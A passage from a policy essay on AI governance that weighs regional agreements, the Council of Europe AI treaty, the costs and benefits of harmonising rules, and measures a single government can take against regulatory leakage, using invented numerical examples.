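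A club for AI would have a harder task. Customs officers can't stop someone from downloading model weights the way they can stop a refrigerator at the border. Manufacturers also found substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas a club without the United States would have to threaten to give up many of the best AI models, and its members might not be willing to carry out that threat.

The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, published in September 2026, argues that regional groups are a more realistic route than worldwide agreement because they already exist and can move faster. They can also tie AI rules to trade. Singapore and Australia have a digital economy agreement that sets binding rules on data flows but treats AI as a matter for cooperation. The article suggests making the AI provisions binding too and copying the approach in larger agreements,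 such as the trans-Pacific trade pact CPTPP. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, is working on a digital economy agreement that will include provisions on AI.

The article also notes that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned xAI's chatbot Grok because people used it to make deepfakes. The bans show that mid-sized countries will shut out a product they consider harmful, though each government acted separately. The article's other precedent, the EU AI Act, is less convincing, because the EU has a parliament and a court that can make and enforce shared laws, and ASEAN has neither.

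Regional rules suit harms such as election deepfakes, which vary with local politics and languages. They are less suited to dangerous AI abilities, since neither ASEAN nor the CPTPP includes the United States or China. The Lowy Institute accepts that different blocs could adopt different standards and create new hurdles for developers. The coalition led by Finland and Norway might be a better starting point for a testing club, but its call for mandatory tests isn't binding.

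### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has sponsored the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU and twenty countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, have signed it. Only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on May 15.

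The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member countries.

Even in force, the treaty would do little to align rules on watermarks or testing. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU will rely on the AI Act, Norway will apply the treaty's own principles and obligations, and Ukraine plans "other appropriate measures". The treaty also largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, although the most valuable safety tests take place at that stage. It may mainly serve to commit governments to shared principles on which they could later build more specific rules.

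### The case against harmonising

To reach agreement, governments often settle for what the least willing one will accept. Whether a weak common rule is better than a strict national one depends on how easily the harm moves. The net-reduction formula, *s* × *e* × (1 − *d*), helps compare the two. In this invented example, the common rule covers nearly everyone but stops only half as much of the harmful activity as the national rule does.

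| | Strict rule in one country | Weaker common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that moves easily | 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.24 | 0.95 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.34 |
| Harm that stays local | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.65 | 0.95 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.36 |

The weaker common rule removes more of a harm that crosses borders easily, such as scam messages, but much less of a local one. Governments can avoid this trade-off by agreeing on a minimum and letting each member set stricter rules, as the Montreal Protocol does. But companies that want a single rulebook will probably ask for the agreement to limit stricter rules, as some American developers have asked Congress to override state laws.

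A common rule can also expose every country to the same mistake. Suppose each design for a watermark rule has a 40% chance of being useless. If ten countries adopt ten different designs, about four will probably fail, and those countries can copy a design that works. If all ten adopt the same design, there is a 40% chance that it fails everywhere and leaves no working alternative to copy.

Governments can reduce this risk by making the technical details easy to change. If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus, they can vote to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The vote needs a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, and the change then binds every member without new ratifications. An AI agreement could use the same procedure for computation thresholds and test methods. Each country would have to let others change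 its obligations against its wishes, which few governments seem ready to do for AI.

Differing rules also serve as experiments. Because California, China and the EU have chosen different rules for marking AI-generated content, researchers can compare the results. They can learn much less if each government measures success in its own way, or not at all. Countries that want to keep their own rules therefore have a reason to harmonise how they collect data.

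Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to avoid. Suppose the weaker common rule against the harm that moves easily takes five years to negotiate. A government that passes nothing in the meantime gives up a reduction of 0.24 a year, or 1.2 in total. The common rule would then improve on the national one by only about 0.10 a year, so making up for the wait would take about 12 years. The government should usually pass its own rule now and revise it if an agreement comes.

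Acting first can make a later agreement harder to reach, because companies and regulators get used to the existing rules, but it can also create demand for one. Lancieri and colleagues explain that competition authorities brought their merger reviews closer together because a single country could block a large international merger, at great cost. They add that this cooperation has been breaking down as governments give more weight to industrial policy, so even successful harmonisation may not last.

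### What one jurisdiction can do alone

A government that can't get agreement, or is still waiting for it, has several ways to limit leakage. Each has a cost.

| Measure | How it limits leakage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the rule to market access | Moving abroad doesn't free a developer from it | Some developers withhold products |
| Put duties on platforms and cloud hosts | It reaches content and models from developers that ignore the rule | More work for intermediaries, and some wrongly labelled posts |
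| Use public purchasing | A contract can cover what a supplier does abroad | Fewer bidders and higher prices |
| Accept foreign tests | Cheaper, faster compliance gives developers less reason to stay away | Dependence on the foreign tester |
| Collect data on leakage | The regulator can see where the safeguard is failing | Staff, reporting duties and some loss of privacy |

The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that smaller democracies are building the leverage to set their own terms for AI companies. A small market still has less leverage than the EU, so it should keep compliance costs low or copy a larger market's rule. Developers that already comply with that rule would then have little reason to leave.

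Duties on intermediaries are most useful when a regulator can't reach the developer. The EU now only encourages hosting services to preserve marks. It could require them to do so, and require cloud companies to watermark text from the open-weight models they run. This would be expensive for small platforms.

Public purchasing can discourage splitting. In the earlier example, with *D* at 15 and *S* at 10, complying everywhere cost the developer 5 more than keeping two versions. If a government offered a contract worth more than 5 in profit, on condition that the supplier marked its text in every country, marking everywhere would become more profitable than splitting. Procurement law and trade agreements may limit conditions that have little to do with what the government is buying, and the government might have to turn down the best model if its developer refused the condition.

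A regulator that accepts foreign tests can limit its dependence on them by repeating a small random sample itself. It should also say in advance what would make it stop accepting them, such as the testing body no longer publishing its methods. Repeating tests requires a permanent team of skilled testers, who will mostly confirm existing results.

A regulator could detect most forms of leakage by tracking three sets of figures. The first is the date on which each major model became available at home and abroad, along with any differences between the versions. A growing gap between the dates suggests that developers are withholding models or releasing them elsewhere first, though the regulator still has to find out why.

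The second is the share of AI content that carries a mark. Regulators can estimate it by generating text samples with each popular system, both at home and abroad, and weighting the results by how much people use each one. Suppose one system accounts for 50% of use and marks its text everywhere, another accounts for 30% and marks it only at home, and a third accounts for 20% and never marks it. The marked share would be 80% at home and 50% abroad, and the 30-point difference measures how much splitting has reduced the rule's reach.

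The third is the use of uncovered systems, which needs a comparison with a similar country that has no rule. Suppose these systems' share of AI use rises from 10% to 16% at home and from 10% to 14% in the other country. The rule then probably accounts for about two of the six points. If the safeguard had blocked requests that made up 8% of all use, and those two points came entirely from people getting round it, *d* would be about a quarter. The regulator should also track what uncovered systems can do, as the AI Security Institute does when it estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

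Companies can easily report release dates, and a small team can generate the samples. Measuring what people use is more intrusive. A paid panel of volunteers is better than a general power to inspect browsing records. But few fraudsters will volunteer, so the panel's figures will probably understate leakage among the people the safeguard is most meant to stop.
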